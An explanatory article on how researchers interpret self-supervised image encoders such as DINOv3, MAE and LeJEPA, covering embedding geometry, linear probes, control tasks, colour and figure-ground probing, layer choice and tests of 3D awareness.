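# Interpreting what self-supervised image models learn: probes, embedding geometry and their limits

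## Self-supervised image models and the features they produce

A self-supervised image model is a neural network that learns to turn pictures into lists of numbers without human labels such as "beagle" or "fire engine". It trains on a task that a computer can set and mark automatically, such as filling in a hidden part of a photograph or matching two crops of it. People usually train these models to get the numbers, which are useful for sorting photographs, estimating depth or grading tumours, rather than to solve the training task itself.

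An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, or feature vector. An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers can measure distances between embeddings, look for clusters among them, or train a small classifier (a probe) to predict some property from them. From this evidence, they have concluded that encoders represent depth, anatomy and many other properties. How far those conclusions hold depends a good deal on how the encoder was trained.

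### From pixels to vectors

Most current encoders are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 256 × 256 photograph with 16-pixel patches yields 256. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a patch vector of fixed length. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training, the position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network must learn from the images which patches are neighbours.

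The sequence also includes the class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. The sequence passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step updates every vector with a weighted mix of all the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. After the last layer, the class token's vector serves as the image vector, though some studies average the patch vectors instead. The patch vectors describe regions of the image, but each also contains information from other patches because of the attention steps.

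Every layer outputs vectors of the same length, so a researcher can take features from any layer, but the choice may change the results. *PoseBench* (2026), a benchmark of what encoders capture about pose, notes that most methods choose the layer by convention or with a brief test. Most studies that interpret encoders use frozen features, meaning that the researcher keeps the encoder's weights fixed, runs images through it and studies the features it produces. Fine-tuning instead adapts the weights to a new task, so a good score may reflect what the encoder learned during fine-tuning.

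### Two ways to compare embeddings

Suppose an encoder turned three photographs of dogs into vectors of only three numbers each: $a = (1, 2, 2)$, $b = (2, 4, 4)$ and $c = (2, 1, 2)$. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The distance from $a$ to $b$ is $\sqrt{1+4+4} = 3$, and the distance from $a$ to $c$ is $\sqrt{1+1+0} \approx 1.41$, so $c$ is closer to $a$ than $b$ is.

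Cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The lengths of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 3, 6 and 3. The cosine of $a$ and $b$ is 18/18 = 1, because $b$ is $a$ doubled. The cosine of $a$ and $c$ is 8/9, or about 0.89, so $b$ is closer to $a$ by this measure. If the researcher first scales every vector to length 1, the two measures always give the same ranking. Without that scaling, the choice of measure matters whenever length carries information, as it does in some encoders.

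### Contrastive learning

The clearest case is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues built mostly from existing parts in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Newer models have replaced it, but researchers still use its terms. For each photograph in a batch, the program makes two altered copies by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. These alterations are called augmentations, and the two copies form a positive pair. All the other copies in the batch act as negatives. For each copy, the network has to pick out its partner from the rest of the batch.

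The loss that scores this choice is InfoNCE, a name that comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In SimCLR's version it reads

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the two copies of one photograph, $z_i$ is the network's output vector for copy $i$, and sim is cosine similarity. A batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ copies, and the sum runs over the $2N-1$ copies other than $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is positive, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the loss depend more on the copies most similar to $i$. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct match, $j$. The loss is $\log(2N-1)$ if all the other copies are equally similar to $i$, and it approaches zero as the probability of the correct match approaches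 one.

InfoNCE therefore rewards features that distinguish one photograph from the rest of the batch and survive the augmentations. It uses no class labels, so two different beagles in one batch count as negatives. Chen and colleagues found that with cropping alone, the network can match two crops of one photograph by their colour histograms, because the crops usually share their colours. Colour distortion prevents this, but it also rewards the network for disregarding colour. If the network's features later group dogs by shape and not by coat colour, the augmentations are part of the reason.

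Van den Oord and colleagues explained the InfoNCE loss as providing a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this explanation in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. They argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, and their corrected version estimates it accurately but yields no better features.

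The vector $z$ in the formula is also not the one that people use afterwards. SimCLR passes the encoder's output $h$ through a small extra network, the projection head, computes the loss on the result, and throws the head away after training. Chen and colleagues tested what the head does by adding random rotations to the augmentations, so that the objective rewarded ignoring them, and then training classifiers to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone. From the head's output the classifiers scored 25.6%, where guessing gives 25%. From $h$ they scored 67.6%. The encoder had kept a good deal of what the objective pushed the head to discard, so nobody can work out what is in the features from the objective alone. (The words vary too. Weng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning*, reserve "embedding" for the head's output, where studies of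 frozen features generally mean $h$.)

Negatives also help prevent collapse. Without them, the network could make positive pairs agree perfectly by giving every image the same vector. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish complete collapse, where all images get nearly identical embeddings, from dimensional collapse, where the embeddings occupy only a low-dimensional subspace. Any objective that rewards agreement needs a way to prevent both.

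### Self-distillation

The DINO family trains two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher, without using negatives. In the training procedure described in *Pretext Matters* (Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues, 2026), both networks receive large crops of an image, the student also receives small ones, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for the large crops. That output is a probability distribution over many learned categories, called prototypes, that no human has named. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. According to *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026), DINOv2-style training also includes a balancing step that spreads the images over the prototypes, so that they cannot all be assigned to one.

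Training rewards features that are the same for a view of a dog's ear as for a view of the whole dog. Sorting views into prototypes during training is already a form of clustering, which makes clusters found later in the features harder to interpret.

*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) recounts that the original DINO drew interest because its attention maps picked out objects that nobody had outlined for it. DINOv2 added curated data and a patch-level task, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden patches. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues describe the current version, DINOv3, in *DINOv3* (2025). Its largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, 40 layers and 4,096-dimensional vectors, and its loss includes a small term that spreads the embeddings of a batch evenly through the space.

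This training uses no labels, but human choices still shape the data. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram images, clustered them by their DINOv2 embeddings and drew a balanced sample of 1.689 billion across the clusters. One batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet-1k, which people assembled around a thousand named categories, many of them dog breeds.

During long DINOv3 training runs, image classification kept improving, but segmentation (labelling each region of an image) got worse after about 200,000 steps. Patch vectors were drifting towards the class token's vector and becoming less specific to their own parts of the image. The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds the penalty $\|X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\|_F^2$, where the rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch vectors scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the same vectors from a teacher saved early in training. Each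 product is a table of cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, and the penalty is the summed squared difference between the two tables. The student's vectors can change without penalty as long as their similarities still match the teacher's. A DINOv3 similarity map in which all of a dog's patches look alike therefore partly reflects similarities that this penalty preserved.

### Predicting what is hidden

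Masked autoencoders (MAE) train without positive pairs. MAE hides 75% of an image's patches, encodes the rest, and uses a small decoder to predict the missing pixels, with mean squared error as the loss. Collapse is not a concern because the decoder cannot reconstruct different images from the same constant vector. The loss rewards encoding anything that accounts for pixel variation, including fur texture and sensor noise as well as objects such as dogs.

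Joint-embedding prediction methods hide parts of an image and predict their embeddings rather than their pixels. In I-JEPA, the encoder processes one region of an image, and a second network predicts the vectors that a copy of the encoder produces for other regions. The copy's weights are a slow moving average of the encoder's. This training rewards the model for learning how the parts of a scene go together, without requiring it to reproduce fine visual detail.

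LeJEPA, recently proposed by Balestriero and LeCun, removes the predictor and the teacher. One term of its loss pulls the embeddings of different views of an image together. The other, SIGReg, pushes the distribution of all embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, which is bell-shaped with the same spread in every direction. SIGReg projects the embeddings onto random lines and compares each projection with the standard bell curve. A linear probe on features from LeJEPA trained only on ImageNet-1k reached 79% accuracy on that dataset. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under strong assumptions, LeJEPA recovers the factors behind the images up to a rotation.

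In practice, the cloud of embeddings is not round. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 64-number embeddings that filled only 32 dimensions, and SIGReg's underlying test still passed 90% of them as isotropic at a batch size of 256. They also show that the two terms conflict, because the term that pulls views together is smallest when ambiguous images, whose views disagree most, get shorter vectors. Trained encoders do shorten them. With such an encoder, the photographs $a$ and $b$ above might show much the same thing, only less clearly in $a$, and cosine similarity would miss that difference.

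Ivezić and colleagues tested how much the objective matters by training the same small vision transformer on the same medical images with MAE, I-JEPA and DINOv3 (minus Gram anchoring), then freezing it. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, I-JEPA scored 98.7% at detecting fatty liver in ultrasound, DINOv3 86.7% and MAE 65.9%. For subtypes of ovarian cancer in tissue slides, DINOv3 scored 92.0%, MAE 73.5% and I-JEPA 55.2%. The team used published settings throughout, so poor tuning may partly explain I-JEPA's near-chance score on tissue. Even so, the results vary too much across objectives and tasks to support a single account of what self-supervised models learn.

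DINOv3 remains the usual point of comparison in 2026. *UltraBench 2* (2026), for instance, tests four of its smaller versions, which learned by imitating the large one. Some newer encoders imitate several models. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, January 2026) describes one that imitates DINOv3, the caption-trained SigLIP2 and the segmentation model SAM3. Structure in C-RADIOv4's features is therefore weak evidence about what emerges without labels.

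### Three claims about dog breeds

Suppose a researcher runs ten thousand photographs of dogs through a frozen encoder and reports that it "has learned breeds". At its most modest, this claim means that a probe trained on the features of half the photographs can name the breed in the other half better than some baseline does. That requires a few combinations of the numbers in the embeddings to separate the breeds, and those combinations may account for a tiny share of the differences between embeddings.

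A stronger claim is that distances in feature space match a structure in the world. To test it, researchers need an independent measure, such as the genetic relatedness of dog breeds, and must check whether breeds that are far apart by that measure are also far apart in feature space. A probe can identify breeds accurately even when this test fails. If scenery dominates the distances, a husky on snow is closer to a Saint Bernard on snow than to a husky on a sofa, but the probe can still tell the two breeds apart. Distances may also track body size closely even though no probe can separate two terrier breeds of the same size.

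The clusters alone do not support the strongest interpretation, that they are real kinds which would exist without this encoder and these photographs. Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the data have gaps. A tight group may consist of dogs at shows, or of small white fluffy dogs from several breeds. Even a perfect match between clusters and breeds would not show that the clusters are real kinds. If someone collected the photographs by searching for breed names, the collection contains few mongrels, and this may be why there is a gap between the beagles and the bassets. Photographs of mongrels might fill that gap, but we could not tell this from the probe's accuracy or the distances within the original collection.

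## What probe accuracy shows

A property is decodable from an encoder's features if a stated kind of probe predicts it from them better than stated baselines do. The most common kind is the linear probe. Given an image's feature vector $h$, it computes

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each label. Multiplying a row by $h$ gives that label's score, $b$ adds a constant to each score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A probe that sorts embeddings of 768 numbers into ten colours has 7,680 weights and ten constants. Training adjusts only these values to raise the probability of the correct labels, and leaves the encoder unchanged.

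In computer vision the method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* by Alain and Bengio (2016). They compared probes to thermometers because a researcher can take readings at every layer without affecting the network. In a ResNet-50 trained with labels to sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first of 16 blocks to 31% after the last.

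### From a score to a claim

A probe's accuracy needs more interpretation than a temperature does. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method as language researchers use it, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that this could be high or low, depending on the comparison. The usual inference from such a score to a claim about the encoder runs as follows, for some property P:

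1. A probe trained on the features of some images predicts P in other images better than the baselines do.
2. The features account for this score, and the probe did not reach it by learning the task from its own labels.
3. The probe responds to P, and not to a cue that tends to go with P.
4. So the encoder encodes P.

We measure a probe's accuracy, but we assume that the features account for it and that the probe responds to the property P itself. Each assumption needs its own tests.

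"Encodes" is also ambiguous. Some readers take it to mean that the encoder uses P in its own computation, which a probe cannot show, and others that the training objective rewarded P. Belinkov describes an experiment that counts against the second reading. Language models were trained on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with their task, yet a probe could still predict the property from their features. An image's rotation could likewise be predicted from SimCLR's features, although the objective pushed the network to ignore it.

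### Information and accessibility

Whatever "encodes" means, it cannot mean that the features hold information about P that the pixels lack. Let $X$ be the image, and let $I(P;X)$ be the mutual information between P and the image, the number of bits by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about P. The information that the image and its features jointly hold about P splits in two ways:

$$I(P;X,h) = I(P;X) + I(P;h \mid X) = I(P;h) + I(P;X \mid h)$$

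The encoder computes $h$ from the image $X$ alone, so $h$ adds no information about $P$ once $X is known, and $I(P;h \mid X) = 0$. Since $I(P;X \mid h)$ cannot be negative, the chain rule for mutual information gives $I(P;h) \le I(P;X)$, which is the data processing inequality.

An encoder need not lose any information about its input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) proves that a text encoder's embeddings contain exactly as much information about a property as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences get the same embeddings. The same reasoning applies to images, because if every photograph gets its own vector, an unlimited decoder could recover the photograph from that vector. By this standard, the raw pixels contain as much information about a dog's breed as DINOv3's features do.

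Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion beside the same image file written as hexadecimal code to illustrate that information can be present but hard to use. The code contains all the information in the image, but a person couldn't quickly recognize the lion from it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. They measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

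$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to P) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(P) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(P \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(P \mid h)$ is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in the family can reach using the features, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(P)$ is the lowest average log loss without them. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the true label. If the family contains every possible function, the usable information, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(P) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(P \mid h)$, equals ordinary mutual information. If the family is restricted, computation can create usable information, as decrypting an intercepted message does.

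For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each black (−1) or white (+1) with equal chance, and let P be whether they match. The pixels determine P, so they hold one bit of information about it. However, a linear probe only adds up weighted pixels, and any weights that raise the score for two white pixels lower it by the same amount for two black ones. The probe gets its lowest average log loss by giving every image a 50% probability of matching, so the usable information is zero. If an encoder instead outputs the product of the two pixels, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, a linear probe gets the full bit from that number.

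So a linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of the model's features predicts P. This matters because later layers and practical classifiers also begin with weighted sums. But the result depends on the choice of probe, and researchers disagree about how to choose one.

### What the probe contributes

A probe with enough weights can fit random labels. With 768 features, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of 769 images, so its accuracy on those training images is not evidence that the features encode the labels. The early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, output a few million numbers per image. Alain and Bengio warned about this problem for those layers and probed a random subset of the numbers instead.

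Testing a probe on new images rules out memorisation if every image has its own random label, but not if groups of images share labels, because the probe can memorise the groups. Hewitt and Liang (2019) based a test on this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 options, using the vectors that the language model ELMo gives to words in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged 17. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember the tag.

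Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered the random-tag score to 80.6% and left the part-of-speech score almost unchanged at 97.2%.

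Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the feature vectors of $n$ examples, but only Alice has the labels. If there are $K$ possible labels and Bob knows nothing, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits. If they share a good probe, a label to which it gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label at 99% costs about a seventieth of a bit. They don't start with a good probe, so Alice sends a small first batch at full price. Both train the same probe on that batch, Alice uses its probabilities to send the next one, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. The total is

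$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{M} \; \sum_{j \in B_m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{m-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of examples in the first batch, $B_2, \ldots, B_M$ are the later batches, and $q_{m-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $m-1$ batches gives to the correct label $y_j$ of example $j$. A pattern that the probe picks up from a few examples gives a short code. Labels that it has to memorise one word at a time stay expensive for much longer.

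A probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random tags. Judged by accuracy alone, the random tags would seem better represented. Code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, and a shorter code indicates better representation. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, while code length ranked them correctly every time.

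Pimentel and colleagues reject the practice of deliberately restricting probes. Any probe's log loss on new data gives a lower bound on the mutual information between features and property, and the best probe gives the tightest bound, so they argue that one should always use the strongest probe available. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and features that hold the answer. They also question why memorising should count against a probe, since so much of knowing a language is memory.

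This argument is right about how much information the features hold, but that question is uninteresting because the features hold about the same information as the input. Pimentel and colleagues say that from a perfect probe we would learn about language and nothing about the encoder, and they recommend developing a proper measure of how easily a probe can extract a property. They compared BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In principle, a word's BERT vector determines the word, so it holds at least as much information as the fixed vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, even though the team trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. With real probes and finite data, ease of extraction affects the result even when the researcher wants to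 measure only the amount of information.

Another objection is that accuracy on a control task may depend on the model as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. If that were so, a probe would score the same on a trained model as on a copy with random weights. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on the language model GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. A linear probe scored 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one. The gap was far larger for their own method, which puts the question into the model's input after a sequence of learned vectors. It scored 74.5% on the trained model and 7.7% on the random one. By selectivity, this method was the worst of the three they compared. It would be the best if the methods were judged by how little they learned about real parts of speech from the random model.

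The likely reason is that training makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to, and the control task depends on that. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the features as much as the probe. It seems safest to use selectivity to compare probes on the same features, and to be careful when using it to compare encoders.

Comparing the encoder with an untrained network tests whether training made P accessible. The network's design can make P more accessible even without training. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The error was 8% on the pixels and fell to 2% on features that the random weights produced, with the largest drop after the first step that sets negative values to zero. As in the two-pixel example, even arbitrary non-linear processing can help a linear probe. If a digit probe scores 98% on a trained encoder, the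 pixels alone may account for 92 points and the untrained network's design for the other six.

### The colour of a banana in a grey photograph

Even without memorising anything, a probe may predict a property from a cue that correlates with it. A probe trained to find huskies, for example, may respond to snow. To rule this out, researchers have to break the link between the property and the cue. Colour is a convenient cue to test because they can remove it from a photograph.

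Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, tested whether an object's usual colour can be decoded from an encoder's output when the photograph does not show it. They collected up to five photographs for each of 708 object classes (50 of them Pokémon) and labelled each class with one of ten colours, taken largely from Wikidata. They converted the photographs to greyscale and spread each one's grey levels over the full range (histogram equalisation), so that overall brightness was less of a clue to the colour. They then trained a linear probe to predict the colour from the average of the frozen encoder's patch vectors.

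The team divided the classes into five groups, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, so a probe tested on the colour of lemons had not been trained on lemons. White was the most common colour, with 99 classes, so always answering "white" would score 13.98%.

The Base version of DINOv2 scored 77.0% on colour photographs, 48.6% on grey ones and 43.8% after equalisation. The other four encoders scored between 40.2% and 42.4% on the equalised pictures, with MAE at 40.3% and the caption-trained CLIP at 41.5%. This ranking means little, because the 95% interval for DINOv2 runs from 37.0% to 50.7% and includes the other four scores. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better on the equalised pictures, up to 48.0% for the one with 1.1 billion parameters. All these scores come from each encoder's best layer, which probably makes them slightly too high.

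The grey pictures might still have contained traces of the original colour. To check, Chen and colleagues took pairs of photographs, each with an original and a version with the object recoloured, such as a blue strawberry, and put both through the same grey processing. A probe for the new colour scored close to its majority baseline. Probes for the object's usual colour, such as red for a strawberry, scored well above their majority baselines on both the original and recoloured pictures, with similar accuracy curves across the layers.

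This is good evidence that the probe was not recovering surface colour, but weaker evidence that it was not using brightness. Equalisation preserves the order of grey levels, so a daffodil that was lighter than the grass behind it is still lighter afterwards. Recolouring controls for this cue only to the extent that it changed how light the objects were.

Holding out whole classes matters a good deal here because a probe can otherwise score well by memorising each class's colour. Suppose someone assigns colours to the 708 classes at random, so that beagles are purple and bananas blue. If the test set is a random fifth of the photographs, a typical class has four photographs in training and one in the test set. Photographs of one class tend to have similar embeddings, so the probe can learn to label vectors near the four training bananas blue and so label the fifth correctly. In the extreme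 case where all photographs of a class have the same embedding, the data are 708 points in 768 dimensions. A linear probe can generally fit any colouring of those points, so it would score 100% on the test set even though the colours were random.

If whole classes are held out for testing instead, the probe trains on about 566 classes, none of them bananas. The banana's colour was drawn at random, independently of the other classes' colours, so the probe will get it right one time in ten on average, whatever it has learned. Memorised class colours therefore cannot explain the 43.8%.

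Some of the colour probe's accuracy might still come from broad categories of object. Leafy things are mostly green, so a probe that responds to foliage would get many unseen plants right. Chen and colleagues do not count this as a confound, because they consider an object's usual colour part of what kind of thing it is, and they found signs of a link between the two. They trained a second probe to name the object and checked whether the colour probe gave the usual colour of the named object, whether or not the name was correct. In the later layers of four of the five encoders, it did so about 55–65% of the time. A baseline that used only broad categories, such as fruit, bird or tool, would show how much of the score depends on finer distinctions.

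### Figure and ground

The colour study removed a cue from every image, so it does not show which cues a probe trained on ordinary photographs uses. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains probes on photographs and then tests them, without retraining, on artificial images that lack particular cues. The probes predict whether a patch belongs to the main object (the figure) or to its surroundings (the ground). The paper tests 25 transformers, including DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE as well as models trained on labels or captions.

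Each photograph shows one dominant object, usually near the middle, so a baseline that used only each patch's position in the frame scored 79.8%. The team also probed the same networks with random weights, which did much worse than the trained ones. A last group of baselines used the true outlines of the regions and picked the figure by a simple rule, such as area or distance from the centre. Area alone scored 92.4%, which makes the trained encoders' 95.8–98.2% look less remarkable.

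For its main test, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* kept each photograph's outlines and filled the regions with random textures or colours. Other test images had no real objects, only a random shape surrounded by background, two regions separated by a curve (so that one is convex), a stripe with parallel edges, or columns of which some are symmetric. People tend to see the surrounded, convex, parallel or symmetric region as the figure. The table gives the paper's reported accuracies in per cent, with the Large version of DINOv3 as an example.

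| Test images | Best location or region baseline | Probes trained on photographs, all 25 encoders | DINOv3, probe trained on photographs | DINOv3, probe trained on these test images' kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced textures | 94.4 | 85.8–98.6 | 96.7 | 99.5 |
| Surrounded shape | 72.1 | 78.7–98.6 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Convex region | 55.0 | 55.5–73.0 | 64.0 | 96.8 |
| Parallel edges | 62.7 | 49.8–65.2 | 59.2 | 91.6 |
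| Symmetric columns | 52.3 | 50.1–56.7 | 53.2 | 80.0 |

Most probes were still accurate on the images with replaced textures, so they cannot have depended mainly on fur or grass. This does not establish that they respond to shape, because the area rule scored 94.4% on the same images, higher than nine of the 25 encoders. The surrounded shapes are better evidence because the team chose their sizes and positions so that the simple rules would do badly, and every encoder beat every baseline.

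The probes also pass the convexity test, but more weakly. They lean towards the convex region, but they are far too confident when they are wrong, perhaps because training on photographs set their confidence. Accuracy doesn't measure this overconfidence, because it counts only which side of 50% a prediction falls on. Log loss does, and by that measure 24 of the 25 probes did worse on the convexity images than a constant prediction of 50% for every patch.

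The result for parallel edges is unclear. Only two encoders beat the area rule, but some did better at later layers than at the one the team had selected using photographs. There is no clear effect for symmetry.

### When a probe fails

DINOv3 retains information about symmetry, despite the 53.2% score. As the last column of the table shows, a probe trained on the symmetric columns themselves scored 80.0% on the same encoder. Symmetry is therefore fairly accessible, but it has little to do with whatever separates objects from backgrounds in photographs. The pattern was similar for a Base-sized FlexiViT, the encoder least robust to new textures. Its probe fell to 85.8% on them, while a probe trained on textured images scored 96.4%.

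A low score from a probe trained directly on the property is stronger evidence, but only that the property is hard to access. Chen and colleagues found an example in mPLUG-Owl, which passes image features from a version of CLIP through a small connecting network to a language model. A linear probe was much less accurate at recognising objects from this version's features than from the original CLIP's, but accuracy rose again after the connecting network. That network gets its information about the image only from CLIP's output, so by the data processing inequality the information must have been in that output. The probe missed it, either because it was not in linear form or because averaging the patch vectors had blurred it.

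When a linear probe fails to predict P, this shows that a linear probe trained on that many labels can't recover P from that vector. A larger probe may succeed, so studies of depth often use non-linear probes, though it is then less clear how much the probe itself contributed to the result.

### The choice of layer

In the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, the last layers were the best place to probe for the class. Self-supervised encoders are not trained to predict a class, and earlier studies disagree about whether it is best to probe their last layer or a middle one.

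Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets, reading features at eight points inside each layer. Researchers usually probe the output of the last layer, but another point often gave higher accuracy, by up to 10 percentage points. The gains were generally larger on datasets that were harder for the encoders. For a DINOv3 model with 307 million parameters, there was no gain on photographs of flowers, where the last layer's output already gave 99.7% accuracy, and a gain of 7 points on rough drawings, where it gave 61.0%.

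The best point to probe was most often inside the small network that processes each vector separately, just after its non-linear step. The vectors there are generally longer than the layer's output, so a probe on them has more weights, which may account for part of the gain. Odonnat and colleagues also say they picked the best point by its test score, so someone choosing a point in advance should not expect the full gain.

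The same layer number can mark different stages of processing in different encoders. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, probed the class token for ImageNet categories and found an accuracy of 60.4% at layer 8 of a 12-layer Base model and 28.9% at layer 8 of a 24-layer Large model. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way through the Base model but only a third of the way through the Large one, so the lower accuracy does not show that the Large model encodes less category information overall.

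Small differences in probe accuracy can be unreliable even between layers of the same encoder. Voita and Titov found that ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% on parts of speech and its second 97.31% with one random seed for the probe, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The code lengths differed clearly with both seeds and favoured the first layer. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure favours the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes use word identity as a shortcut to part of speech. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on whether that shortcut should count.

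The figure-ground study gives the clearest example of probe scores meaning different things at different layers. On photographs, probes on the early layers did better than trivial guessing, and accuracy peaked near the middle of the network. On the artificial images, the early-layer probes fell to around chance, while middle-layer probes for many encoders still found the surrounded shape. The early layers contained cues that accompany objects in photographs, so a test on photographs alone would have wrongly suggested that these layers found the object.

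## Depth and three-dimensional structure

The figure-ground probes separated an object from its background, which requires only the flat picture. Researchers also claim that encoders trained on flat pictures represent the three-dimensional space they show. The usual starting point for this claim is *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, in which El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for a "3D aware" encoder. The encoder's features should represent the visible surface, meaning how far away each point is and which way the surface faces there. They should also be consistent across views, so that one physical point gets similar features in photographs taken from different positions.

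An encoder's features could support depth prediction without supporting point matching across viewpoints, or the reverse. If an encoder output only each patch's distance from the camera, a depth probe would score perfectly. But if the photographer took a step back, the features of every point would change, and the corner of a table would match whatever was now at its old distance. If an encoder instead gave every point in a room a random serial number that stayed the same from all viewpoints, matching would be perfect, but a probe could learn nothing about depth in new rooms.

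### Probing depth and orientation

El Banani and colleagues compared 26 frozen models, including DINOv2, MAE, CLIP, the image classifier DeiT III and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with distances from a depth sensor, and NAVI, which pairs photographs of a few dozen objects with accurate 3D models. Their probes predicted each pixel's depth and surface normal, an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the surface.

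The probe is a small convolutional network that reads features from several layers at once (6, 9 and 12 in a 12-layer transformer). For each pixel of an indoor scene it assigns probabilities $p_k$ to 256 distances $d_k$ between 0 and 10 metres, and predicts the weighted average

$$\hat{d} = \sum_{k=1}^{256} p_k d_k$$

El Banani and colleagues chose not to use a linear probe. They argue that good features should separate categories linearly, but that there is no clear reason why depth should be linear in the features, and that the information may be spread over several layers. The choice is reasonable, though a probe of this size may compute some of the depth itself rather than just read it from the features. *SOCO* (2026), a recent benchmark of object matching, uses the same design.

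The table shows results for six of the models, all Base-sized except Stable Diffusion. The depth and surface-normal scores are for NYUv2 rooms. The matching scores, explained below, are for NAVI objects and use the layer of each model that performs best on average over all angles.

| Model | Training | Depth within a factor of 1.25 (%) | Error in normals (degrees) | Correct matches, views 0–30° apart (%) | Correct matches, views 90–120° apart (%) |
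|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 93.4 | 22.4 | 90.6 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III | Labels | 86.9 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from captions | 82.6 | 24.7 | 91.2 | 11.1 |
| DINO | Self-supervised | 80.4 | 28.4 | 87.2 | 20.6 |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 67.9 | 30.3 | 76.9 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 52.1 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 10.7 |

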